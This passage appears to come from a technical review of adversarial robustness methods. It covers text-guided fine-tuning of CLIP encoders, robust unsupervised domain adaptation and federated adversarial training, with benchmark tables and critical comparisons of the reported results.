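| Image only (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
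| Text only (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each encoder protects only its own kind of input. Although the two were trained separately, they work together with little drop in performance because both training losses keep the vectors close to those of the original CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test an attacker who changes the picture and the text together.

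LEAF also made searching for pictures with a text query more robust. When an attack changed two characters in the query, the robust model ranked the right picture first for 40.2% of queries, compared with 30.7% for the ordinary model. Without an attack, the robust model did so for 48.7% and the ordinary model for 49.1%.

### QT-AFT: guiding the attack with captions

FARE's attack moves the features as far as possible in any direction, including directions that would not change a classifier's answer. Waseda and colleagues argue that this makes it a poor match for attacks that use text. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a contrastive loss to FARE's:

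$$L = \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_j))/\tau}}$$

Here t is a caption of about 50 words that a vision-language model wrote for the picture, and the sum runs over all the captions $t_j$ in the batch. The attack maximises both terms together, and training minimises them. Nobody has to label the pictures, although the captioning model learned from text.

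Waseda and colleagues measured how similar ImageNet pictures were to their captions before and after each attack. The similarity was 0.313 before the attack and fell to 0.203 under TeCoA's attack, 0.157 under FARE's and 0.091 under QT-AFT's. TeCoA's attack mainly removes the similarity to the class name and leaves much of the other content in place.

They then fine-tuned a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They tested it with the full AutoAttack at the same budget on up to 1,000 images from each of 16 other datasets.

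| Fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE's loss plus class names | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Adding class names to FARE raised robust accuracy by about one point, and adding captions raised it by more than three. The content of the captions also matters. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, removing nouns lowered it to 23.2%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 24.0%.

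On ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% compared with 54.5%) but lower average robust accuracy (24.7% compared with 25.5%). The robust ranking again depends on PCAM, where FARE scored 48.0% with and without an attack, while QT-AFT fell from 60.7% to 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT has the higher average robust accuracy, at 24.3% compared with 23.5%.

### SAFT: several descriptions of each class

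In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the class labels but replaced the single caption per class with several descriptions. They had found that an attack on "a photo of a …" may work only against that wording. In a test on six kinds of animal, such attacks always lowered the image's similarity to the original caption, but lowered its similarity to richer descriptions in only 64.8% of cases.

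In SAFT, a method by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, a language model describes what each class looks like. SAFT keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name, to remove invented ones, and the attack lowers the picture's average similarity to all five. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 1/255. On 15 other datasets, under 100-step PGD with the same limit, SAFT had 35.4% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for TeCoA and 17.9% for FARE. FARE had the highest clean accuracy, 58.7% compared with SAFT's 55.3%.

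They left FARE out of their AutoAttack comparison, where SAFT scored 30.1% and TeCoA 23.6%. SAFT's figure may also be unreliable. Its default loss comes from TGA-ZSR, a method that controls which parts of a picture the encoder attends to. Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at 1/255, but Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, measured 0.07%. The two groups fine-tuned on different datasets, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

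SAFT's results for ViT-L/14 probably contain an error. On three datasets, its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places, which suggests that someone copied the wrong numbers. On the other 12 datasets, SAFT still leads FARE by 49.0% to 37.9%.

### AdvFLYP: captions from the web

Xing and colleagues changed the training data as well as the loss. Their method, AdvFLYP, resumes CLIP's original contrastive training with a million pictures and captions from the web, but attacks the pictures and freezes the text encoder. Since the loss compares every picture with every caption in the batch, PGD perturbs all the pictures in the batch together. The full version adds two penalties, one for changes in the image vectors and one for changes in the probabilities of matching each caption.

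They compared the methods on 14 datasets with ViT-B/32. All the encoders were fine-tuned at 1/255 with two PGD steps.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% | 3.4% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% | 19.0% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% |

The contrastive loss alone does not explain the gain. When Xing and colleagues used it on ImageNet with class names as captions, robust accuracy at 1/255 was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's. Machine-written captions for ImageNet helped, but less than the web data. Clean and robust accuracy improved with more web pairs, up to the one million they tried.

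### Whether text now beats FARE

Text guidance gives higher average robust accuracy than FARE in every case except QT-AFT on ViT-L/14, and that exception depends on PCAM. The lead is largest on small encoders at 1/255, where SAFT and AdvFLYP are about 17 points ahead of FARE. At 4/255, QT-AFT leads by 3.4 points on ViT-B/16. FARE keeps more clean accuracy than SAFT and AdvFLYP on ViT-B/32, but not more than QT-AFT.

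The 17-point lead probably overstates the advantage of text, because a training budget of 1/255 seems to suit FARE poorly. In Xing and colleagues' tests, FARE training at this budget lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by less than 3 points, so it had barely changed the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE resisted attacks of 2/255 better when trained at 4/255 than at 2/255. The encoder trained at 4/255 also beat TeCoA trained at 2/255, both on clean images and at both attack budgets. Neither of the 2026 comparisons trained FARE at several budgets and compared it with the text-guided methods at equal clean accuracy, which would be a fairer test.

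All these budgets are also far below the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and robustness at 1/255 is weak evidence of robustness to larger attacks. AdvFLYP's average accuracy under AutoAttack is about 4% at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 alone, Schlarmann and colleagues' larger FARE encoder reached 34.6% at 4/255, while the best specialised networks exceed 70% at 8/255. The comparison is not exact, since CLIP enlarges the small pictures before classifying them and was not fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

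FARE has more direct evidence for vision-language models than the newer image methods, which are tested mainly on zero-shot classification, with some image–text retrieval for SAFT. QT-AFT includes FARE's loss, so its vectors should also stay close to the originals. AdvFLYP's penalty compares vectors only after scaling them to the same length, so its encoder may have the same problem as TeCoA's when it is put into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

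## Robustness in a new domain that has no labels

A network that resists attacks on one kind of image may fail on another. For example, a shop may have labelled product photos but want to classify customers' unlabelled snapshots. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a model for this situation. The product photos are the source domain, the snapshots are the target domain, and the aim is high accuracy on the target. Unlike in most semi-supervised learning, the unlabelled images look different from the labelled ones, so a classifier trained on the product photos makes more mistakes on the snapshots.

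### How ordinary domain adaptation works

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, start from a well-known bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \gamma$$

The divergence d(S,T) is large when the available classifiers can easily tell source images from target images. The last term, γ, is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains. Nobody can compute γ without target labels, so most methods assume it is small and reduce the other two terms.

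DANN, a widely used method, adds a network that predicts an image's domain from its features. The encoder learns features that are useful for classifying source images but not for predicting the domain. A classifier that works on the source should then work on the target too.

Such models have little or no robustness. On VisDA, whose two domains are computer-rendered objects and real photographs, Wang and colleagues measured 73.0% clean accuracy for DANN and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 2/255.

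### Why adversarial training conflicts with adaptation

The usual attack needs labels, and only the source images have them. Adversarial training on the VisDA source images alone gave 36.2% clean accuracy on the target and 28.5% under AutoAttack. Aligning the attacked source images with clean target images raised these figures to 57.2% and 33.2%, but clean accuracy was still 16 points below DANN's.

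A smoothness loss can use target images without labels, but Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, argue that it interferes with alignment. Let h(x) be the network's prediction on a clean target image and h(x̃) its prediction on the perturbed version. Then

$$\text{err}(h(\tilde x)) + \text{err}(h(x)) \;\le\; \text{dis}\big(h(\tilde x), h(x)\big) + 2\,\text{err}(h(x))$$

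where err is the error rate and dis is the rate of disagreement. Smoothness training reduces the disagreement, while domain adaptation reduces the error on clean images. Both change h(x). In TRADES, the label keeps the clean prediction in place. Without a label, the network can also remove a disagreement by changing a correct prediction on the clean image to match the wrong one on the perturbed image.

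Huang and colleagues tested this on Office-31, a set of office objects photographed in three ways. Adding TRADES to CDAN, a method related to DANN, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.5% to 32.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.2% to 78.8%.

### Borrowing features from robust teachers

In *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did not run adversarial attacks during adaptation. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) methods usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, and they first tried replacing it with an adversarially trained one. With CDAN on VisDA, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to 41.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.0%. With some other UDA methods, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

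Their own method, robust feature adaptation (RFA), starts from a network trained against very small perturbations, which costs little clean accuracy. Four more robust ImageNet networks act as teachers, one chosen at random at each step. For a batch of b images, RFA computes how similar each image's features are to those of every other image. It does this for the teacher and for the student, and penalises the difference between the two tables of similarities, $G_T$ and $G_S$:

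$$L_{\text{RFA}} = \frac{1}{b^2}\,\|G_T - G_S\|_F^2$$

The norm sums the squared differences over all pairs. RFA adds this loss, summed over several layers, to the ordinary UDA loss. The student has to copy only which images the teacher's features make similar, not the features themselves, which matters because the teacher learned a different task. On VisDA, the similarity loss gave 47.7% robust accuracy, compared with 8.3% for copying the features directly.

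RFA needs no target labels, but someone must first train the teachers on labelled ImageNet photographs. Much of the robustness also comes from the starting network. On VisDA, RFA reached 40.6% when it started from the slightly robust network and only 7.6% when it started from an ordinary one.

### Self-training on the target images

Another approach is to give the target images pseudo-labels and attack them directly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SRoUDA*, keep improving the labeller while the robust network trains:

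1. Train a labeller by ordinary UDA, with small random patches of some target images blanked out.
2. Copy its weights into a second network, which will become the robust one.
3. For each batch of target images, take pseudo-labels from the labeller, attack the images with PGD, and train the robust network on the results.
4. Measure the robust network's loss on labelled source images, and adjust the labeller to reduce that loss.
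5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Step 4 uses the only available labels to evaluate the pseudo-labels. It assumes that pseudo-labels that help on the source also help on the target.

On Office-31, SRoUDA had 87.3% clean accuracy and 75.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training on pseudo-labels without step 4 had 79.8% and 53.2%. However, the feedback does not always help. With CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, the simpler method was better on both measures, and its robust accuracy was 36.9% compared with SRoUDA's 31.6%.

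*Towards Trustworthy Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) also builds on self-training with two models, but derives its losses from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

### DART: a bound on the robust target error

Wang and colleagues extended the classical bound to attacks. Write $X_S$ for the source images and $\tilde X_T$ for the perturbed target images. Up to a sampling error that shrinks as the datasets grow,

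$$\text{robust target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \max_{\tilde X_T}\big[d(X_S,\tilde X_T) + 2\gamma(\tilde X_T)\big]$$

The attacker now chooses the target images that make the divergence and γ largest together. Because γ may no longer be small, Wang and colleagues replace it with something they can train on, the current network's own error on the source and perturbed target images. Their method, Divergence Aware adveRsarial Training (DART), minimises

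$$L(\text{source}) + \max_{\tilde X_T}\big[\lambda_1\,\Omega(X_S,\tilde X_T) + \lambda_2\, L(\tilde X_T,\hat Y_T)\big]$$

where Ω is an estimate of the divergence, such as DANN's, and $\hat Y_T$ are pseudo-labels. PGD therefore looks for perturbations that make a target image both easy to misclassify and unlike the source images.

The theory motivates this loss but does not guarantee that it works. Once γ is replaced, the right-hand side of the bound contains twice the robust target error on the training images, so the bound would hold even without the divergence term. Only experiments can show whether that term is useful. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of DART. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for three pairs of domains: house numbers to handwritten digits, synthetic digits to handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and photographs to sketches.

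| Version of DART | House numbers → handwriting | Synthetic → coloured | Photos → sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.2% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| No divergence term | 90.8% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| No pseudo-label term | 81.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Pseudo-labels fixed at the start | 85.1% | 55.5% | 75.4% |
| Pseudo-labels from the current network | 95.9% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

Both terms help. The complete version replaces its labeller with the current network only when clean accuracy improves on a small validation set. That set has labels from the target domain, which a real user may not have.

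### Results on a shared benchmark

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on four collections with a total of 46 domain pairs, using separate test images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. ARTUDA, an earlier method from Lo and Patel's *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), combines DANN with a smoothness loss like that of TRADES.

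| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 69.9 / 53.4 | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
| SRoUDA | 73.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 51.2 |
| TRADES on fixed pseudo-labels | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
| DART, clean source images | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |
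| DART, attacked source images | 77.8 / 73.9 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 84.4 / 72.2 | 77.6 / 70.6 |

DART does best overall, but the simple method in the fourth row is close behind on three of the collections. It trains a DANN, uses it to label the target images once, and then runs TRADES on them, much as robust self-training does. This simple method beats SRoUDA under AutoAttack on all four collections, by 18 points on VisDA. SRoUDA may have been at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues used the same image distortions for every method instead of SRoUDA's own.

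The simple method also shows that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, since its clean accuracy on PACS and VisDA is higher than DANN's. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, because in the simple method one network adapts and a different one learns to resist attacks.

All these figures depend on having some target labels. Wang and colleagues set aside a tenth to a fifth of the target images as a labelled validation set and used it to choose the settings of every method. They describe the results as an upper bound on what a user without such labels could expect.

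### Adapting first and adding robustness afterwards

Huang and colleagues based their method, Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training, on this separation. It is also shortened to DART, but it differs from Wang and colleagues' method.

1. Train a model by any ordinary UDA method and freeze it as the teacher.
2. Attack each target image with the teacher's pseudo-label.
3. Train a student to give the perturbed image the same class probabilities as the teacher gives the clean one.
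4. Also train the student to match the teacher's features and probabilities on the clean image.

The losses on the probabilities give less weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain. With h* for the teacher, the corresponding bound is

$$\text{err}(h(\tilde x)) + \text{err}(h(x)) \;\le\; \text{dis}\big(h(\tilde x), h^*(x)\big) + \text{dis}\big(h(x), h^*(x)\big) + 2\,\text{err}(h^*(x))$$

This follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any reference classifier h*. Setting h* = h recovers the earlier bound, so the theory alone does not show that a separate teacher is better. In practice, the teacher helps because it is frozen, so a mistake on a perturbed image cannot change the target for the clean one.

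Huang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on several methods. In this table, CDAN is the starting point for TRADES and for the two-step method.

| Method | Office-31, clean | Office-31, AutoAttack | Office-Home, clean | Office-Home, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN, no defence | 88.2% | 12.5% | 68.9% | 18.5% |
| CDAN with TRADES | 78.8% | 32.8% | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| ARTUDA | 63.6% | 56.5% | 42.3% | 25.9% |
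| RFA | 78.9% | 55.0% | 55.1% | 26.8% |
| SRoUDA | 83.2% | 75.4% | 66.8% | 61.3% |
| Two-step method | 88.0% | 84.9% | 66.6% | 63.4% |

For SRoUDA on Office-Home, the table uses the averages of the twelve individual results. Huang and colleagues report averages of 60.1% and 54.7%, which do not match those results and make their lead under AutoAttack look like 9 points instead of 2. On Office-31, most of the lead comes from one pair of domains, on which SRoUDA scored only 22.4%. On DomainNet, a harder collection with 345 classes, the two-step method averages 18.0% under AutoAttack across the 20 pairs they tested, and SRoUDA averages 18.8%. The two-step method has higher clean accuracy there, at 38.1% compared with 29.7%.

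The high robust accuracies may also be inflated, for two reasons. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same target images, and adversarially trained networks can be far more robust on their training images than on new ones. Their attack also seems weak. Undefended CDAN kept 35.7% accuracy on Office-31 under their PGD attack, which had a stated limit of 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Awais and colleagues measured 0% for CDAN with a stated limit of 3, presumably 3/255.

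### Attacking with true labels instead of pseudo-labels

Huang and colleagues also tested whether wrong pseudo-labels weaken the attack used in training. On Office-Home, they generated the training attacks once with pseudo-labels and once with the true target labels, and left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Labels used for the training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
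| Pseudo-labels | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| True labels | 66.9% | 66.8% |

The difference is tiny, as we should expect. For the roughly two thirds of images that the teacher labels correctly, the two attacks use the same label. If the teacher mistakes a cat for a dog, the student's training target is still mostly "dog". An attack on the label "dog" then pushes the student away from that target, as smoothness training requires.

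The student learned from the same teacher in both cases, so the experiment does not show that wrong pseudo-labels are harmless as training targets. When Huang and colleagues trained the teacher on true target labels, the student's clean accuracy on Office-31 rose to 100% and its robustness improved. In Wang and colleagues' tests, where pseudo-labels also served as training targets, keeping them fixed from the start lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 to 13 points.

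The test could also have missed a real difference. The robust accuracies in the table come from a repeated version of FGSM, which lowered the average accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Huang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the version trained with true labels.

Large or complex target domains produce more wrong pseudo-labels to train on (*TAROT*, 2025). A fixed labeller is less likely to reinforce the network's own mistakes, but its original errors remain. *TAROT* therefore uses pseudo-labels but also aligns the source and target domains.

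*A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead filters the pseudo-labels. It fine-tunes part of CLIP on attacked source images, then adds target images whose pseudo-labels have confidence above a threshold. The threshold falls during training, so the most reliable labels come first. The reported gains over earlier methods average 10.2% in clean accuracy and 15.8% in robustness on three datasets, though some of the gain may come from starting with CLIP.

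## Federated adversarial training: the basic algorithm and its losses

Federated adversarial training lets clients train a shared network without giving any one party access to all the images, which the methods for missing labels still require. Each client runs ordinary adversarial training on its own labelled images, and a server averages the resulting networks, as in FedAvg. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was the first published study of this combination. Federating the training reduces robustness only slightly when all clients hold similar data, but much more when their data differ.

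### One round of training

The objective is a weighted sum of the clients' own min-max objectives:

$$\min_\theta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(\theta), \qquad F_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Client k holds the $n_k$ examples in $D_k$, and n is the total number of examples across all clients. This sum equals the ordinary adversarial objective on the pooled data, so federated training changes only how it is minimised. One round works as follows.

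1. The server sends the current weights $\theta_t$ to the clients taking part.
2. Each client takes a batch of its own images and runs PGD on them against its own copy of the network.
3. It updates its copy on the perturbed images.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has gone through its data E times, then returns its weights $\theta_t^k$.
5. The server averages the returned weights as in FedAvg.

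Some groups perturb only part of each batch. The messages are the same size as in ordinary federated learning, but the clients compute more. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2022), in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, estimate that running s PGD steps on a fraction r of each batch multiplies a client's work by about 1 + rs. Their experiments used seven steps on half of each batch, which works out to about 4.5 times the work of ordinary training.

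Averaging adversarially trained networks can work for the same reason that averaging works in FedAvg. In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) trained two clients from the same starting weights on similar shares of CIFAR-10. The averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either client's network, on both clean and adversarial images.

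### Every client attacks a different network

At the start of a round, all clients have the same weights, so their first attacks target the shared network. As in FedAvg, a single gradient step per client would therefore still match pooled training. From the second step on, client k searches for

$$\delta_k = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta^k, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\theta^k$ are its own current weights. These already differ from the other clients' weights and from the average that the server will compute. A perturbation that is the worst case for $\theta^k$ may be nearly harmless to the averaged network.

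A linear classifier with two weights can illustrate this. Suppose local training gives one client the weights (2, −1) and another the weights (−1, 2). For a positive example, the attack on the first client lowers the first coordinate by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces that client's score by 3ε. The attack on the second client does the reverse. The averaged network has the weights (0.5, 0.5), and neither attack changes its score. The strongest attack on the averaged network lowers both coordinates, and neither client has trained on that attack.

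Real networks won't drift apart this neatly, but Shah and colleagues suspected the same mechanism. As local training goes on, a client's adversarial examples fit its own data and model more closely and differ more from those of other clients. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a client's attack targets a decision boundary already biased by its own data, and training on the resulting images strengthens the bias. Ordinary federated learning also has client drift, but its training images do not change with the model.

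### Losses with identically distributed clients

The table compares the robust accuracy of pooled and federated training under PGD. The rows with 51 clients come from Zizzo and colleagues, and those with five come from Shah and colleagues. The budgets of 0.3 and 0.15 are for pixel values between 0 and 1. NIN and VGG-9 are fairly small convolutional networks. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

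| Dataset | Clients | Attack | Pooled | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 40 steps, 0.3 | 92.8% | 90.9% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51 | 15 steps, 0.15 | 80.4% | 69.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 51 | 10 steps, 8/255 | 38.6% | 35.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 5 | 10 steps, 8/255 | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 5 | 10 steps, 8/255 | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| EMNIST | 5 | 10 steps, 0.3 | 72% | 72% | 58% |

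With five IID clients and one local pass per round, Shah and colleagues found no drop in robust accuracy and a drop of at most half a point in clean accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points, although their clients also held equal shares of similar data. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on the other two datasets.

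The training settings are a more likely cause of the 11-point loss on Fashion-MNIST than client drift. Each client ran its own copy of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients, and Zizzo and colleagues found federated adversarial training very sensitive to such choices throughout their study. Drift probably does not explain the loss, because the clients sent their updates after every batch and their networks had almost no time to diverge.

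Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, also found that federated adversarial training with IID data across clients gave about the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as adversarial training on the pooled data.

### Losses from non-IID data

For the last column of the table, Shah and colleagues gave each client images from every class, but most came from a few classes. With five clients, each had about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 9,200 from two classes and 800 from the other eight. Robust accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by 6 to 14 points. IID clients lost none in the same set-up, so the whole drop comes from the uneven split.

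Shah and colleagues present this as a larger drop than ordinary federated training suffers, in clean as well as robust accuracy. Their figures support only part of that claim. An ordinary network has no robust accuracy to lose, since it scores 0% under this attack even with pooled data. Clean accuracy fell as follows between pooled and non-IID training:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
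|---|---|---|
| NIN | 88% to 78.5% | 75% to 67% |
| VGG-9 | 91% to 86% | 75% to 68.5% |
| EMNIST network | 87% to 82.5% | 84.5% to 84% |

Adversarial training lost more clean accuracy only for VGG-9.

Better evidence for the claim comes from Aldahdooh and colleagues, who trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with five clients. The networks started from ImageNet weights and trained for 50 rounds with one local pass each. These are the results for ViT-S, a small transformer, with robust accuracy under 7-step PGD at 8/255:

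| Classes per client | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten (IID) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 35.6% |
| four | 96.1% | 75.2% | 29.6% |
| two | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.8% |

When each client had only two classes, clean accuracy fell by 14 points under ordinary training and by 24 under adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell by more than two thirds. The difference in clean accuracy again depends on the network. TNT-S, a transformer of similar size, lost about 26 points under both kinds of training.

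Dang and colleagues also gave each client data from two classes. Clean accuracy dropped from 66.2% to 57.8%. Robust accuracy fell by 23.4% under PGD and by 25% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a mistake.

Zizzo and colleagues tested a more realistic split than these artificial ones, using a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with each of 3,500 users holding their own writing. Three users took part in each round. Training failed to converge when the clients perturbed half or all of each batch, but it worked when they perturbed 10% of each batch for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300.

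The resulting network had 72.3% clean accuracy and 33.7% accuracy under PGD with up to 40 steps and a budget of 0.3. Pooled adversarial training gave 82.1% and 37.2%, so clean accuracy fell more than robustness here. The comparison is not exact, because the pooled network used a different optimiser. Pooled training had the same trouble converging, so the instability did not come from the federated setting alone.

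The robust accuracies are also too high. When Zizzo and colleagues repeated the test with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, every network trained on these characters lost another 10% to 20%. The drop was larger than they had expected, and they could not explain it. Zizzo, Shah, Aldahdooh and their colleagues all relied on PGD and did not run AutoAttack. Differences between pooled and federated training under the same attack are therefore more reliable than the accuracies themselves.

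### More local passes

Adversarial training also needs more rounds. With five non-IID clients and one local pass per round, the NIN network of Shah and colleagues took about 300 rounds to converge under ordinary training and 800 under adversarial training. With 5 or 20 local passes per round, accuracy under 10-step PGD rose much faster, almost to the level that a single pass reached after 800 rounds, but then dropped significantly as training continued.

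Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to drift. They compared clients' networks using a score between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly two layers represent the same images. For two of the five clients, the scores were lower with 50 local passes than with 20, and generally lower under adversarial training than under ordinary training. The layers near the output differed most. Aldahdooh and colleagues also found that the first layers of their clients' transformers grew more alike during training, while drift persisted in later layers.

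Shah and colleagues explain why the damage appears late by citing earlier findings that a network's final robustness depends mainly on the adversarial examples from the last part of training, so early drift would do little harm. Robust overfitting could also contribute. With 20 local passes in each of 100 rounds, each client trains on its small dataset 2,000 times, and pooled adversarial training loses robustness after far fewer passes. Running the same number of passes with IID clients would help separate the two causes, but Shah and colleagues report no such test.

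### FedDynAT

Their method, FedDynAT, uses many local passes at first and few at the end. The number of passes in round t is

$$E_t = \left\lceil E_0\, \gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor} \right\rceil$$

so it starts at $E_0$ and shrinks by the factor γ every F rounds, down to one. With $E_0$ = 50, γ = 0.5 and F = 5, each client makes 50 passes per round for five rounds, then 25 per round for the next five, then 13, and so on.

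The second part is FedCurv, an existing aggregation rule for non-IID data, which adds a penalty to the loss of client k:

$$\lambda \sum_{j\ne k} (\theta-\theta^j)^\top \mathrm{diag}(I^j)\,(\theta-\theta^j)$$

Here $\theta^j$ are the weights that client j returned in the previous round, and $I^j$ is its Fisher information, which measures how strongly client j's predictions depend on each weight. A client can therefore change weights that matter little to the others, but the loss penalises changes to the important ones.

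With a fixed number of local passes, this penalty helped some networks more than others. After 50 rounds with five clients and 50 local passes, it raised NIN's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 24.5% to 32.0%, but VGG-9's only from 30.6% to 32.0%.

The next table separates the two parts of FedDynAT. It gives robust accuracy under 10-step PGD for five non-IID clients.

| Network | Rounds | FedAvg, fixed E | FedCurv, fixed E | FedAvg, changing E | FedDynAT |
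|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 50 | 27.8% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 35.3% |
| NIN | 100 | 35.0% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| VGG-9 | 20 | 31.0% | 31.3% | 35.7% | 35.8% |
| VGG-9 | 50 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| EMNIST | 20 | 50.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| EMNIST | 50 | 54.3% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 58.3% |

Most of the gain comes from varying the number of passes. Adding FedCurv to that improves results by less than a point, and on EMNIST it slightly lowers them. It helps more for NIN with ten clients, where it raises robust accuracy after 100 rounds from 31.4% to 33.3%. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over plain averaging nearly disappears with more rounds.

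The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods with a fixed E, because Shah and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 20 local passes and kept the number that gave the best clean accuracy. A different choice might have given better robust accuracy, especially for NIN after 50 rounds.

FedDynAT mainly saves rounds. Each cell below gives the number of rounds, then robust accuracy under 10-step PGD.

| Network | Clients | FedDynAT | FedAvg with one local pass |
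|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 5 | 100 / 35.9% | 800 / 36.0% |
| VGG-9 | 5 | 50 / 35.6% | 300 / 35.7% |
| EMNIST | 5 | 50 / 58.0% | 150 / 58.0% |
| NIN | 10 | 100 / 33.3% | 1,400 / 31.2% (not converged) |
| VGG-9 | 10 | 50 / 32.7% | 900 / 33.9% (not converged) |
| EMNIST | 10 | 100 / 56.5% | 250 / 56.5% |

It does not recover the robustness lost to non-IID data. NIN stays at 36% with five clients, compared with 42% for pooled training. Communication also falls by a smaller proportion than the number of rounds, because clients must send the Fisher information along with the weights, which at least doubles each upload. The extra local passes need not increase total computation. The example schedule takes 575 passes over 100 rounds, fewer than the 800 that FedAvg needs with one pass per round.

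Other rules against drift can reduce robustness. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested FedProx, FedGate and SCAFFOLD on 12 transformers with four classes per client. Robust accuracy under 7-step PGD was lower than with FedAvg in 35 of the 36 cases. For ViT-S, it was between 20% and 22% with the three rules and 29.6% with FedAvg. They used only one local pass per round, which leaves less drift to correct, and stopped after 50 rounds, although robust accuracy was still rising slowly under some of the rules. They also took FedProx's penalty strength from work on ordinary training. Rules designed for adversarial training on skewed data do better.

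### Convergence proofs

*Federated Adversarial Learning* (Li, Song and Yang, 2022) proves that FedAvg with adversarial training converges for a simple kind of network when clients take several local steps on non-IID data. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the proof covers a very wide two-layer network with a particular random initialisation, and a server that gives every client equal weight. It also assumes separable data, which roughly means that the training points lie far enough apart. The proof bounds the adversarial loss on the training data, but does not cover the deep networks in the experiments or robustness on new images.

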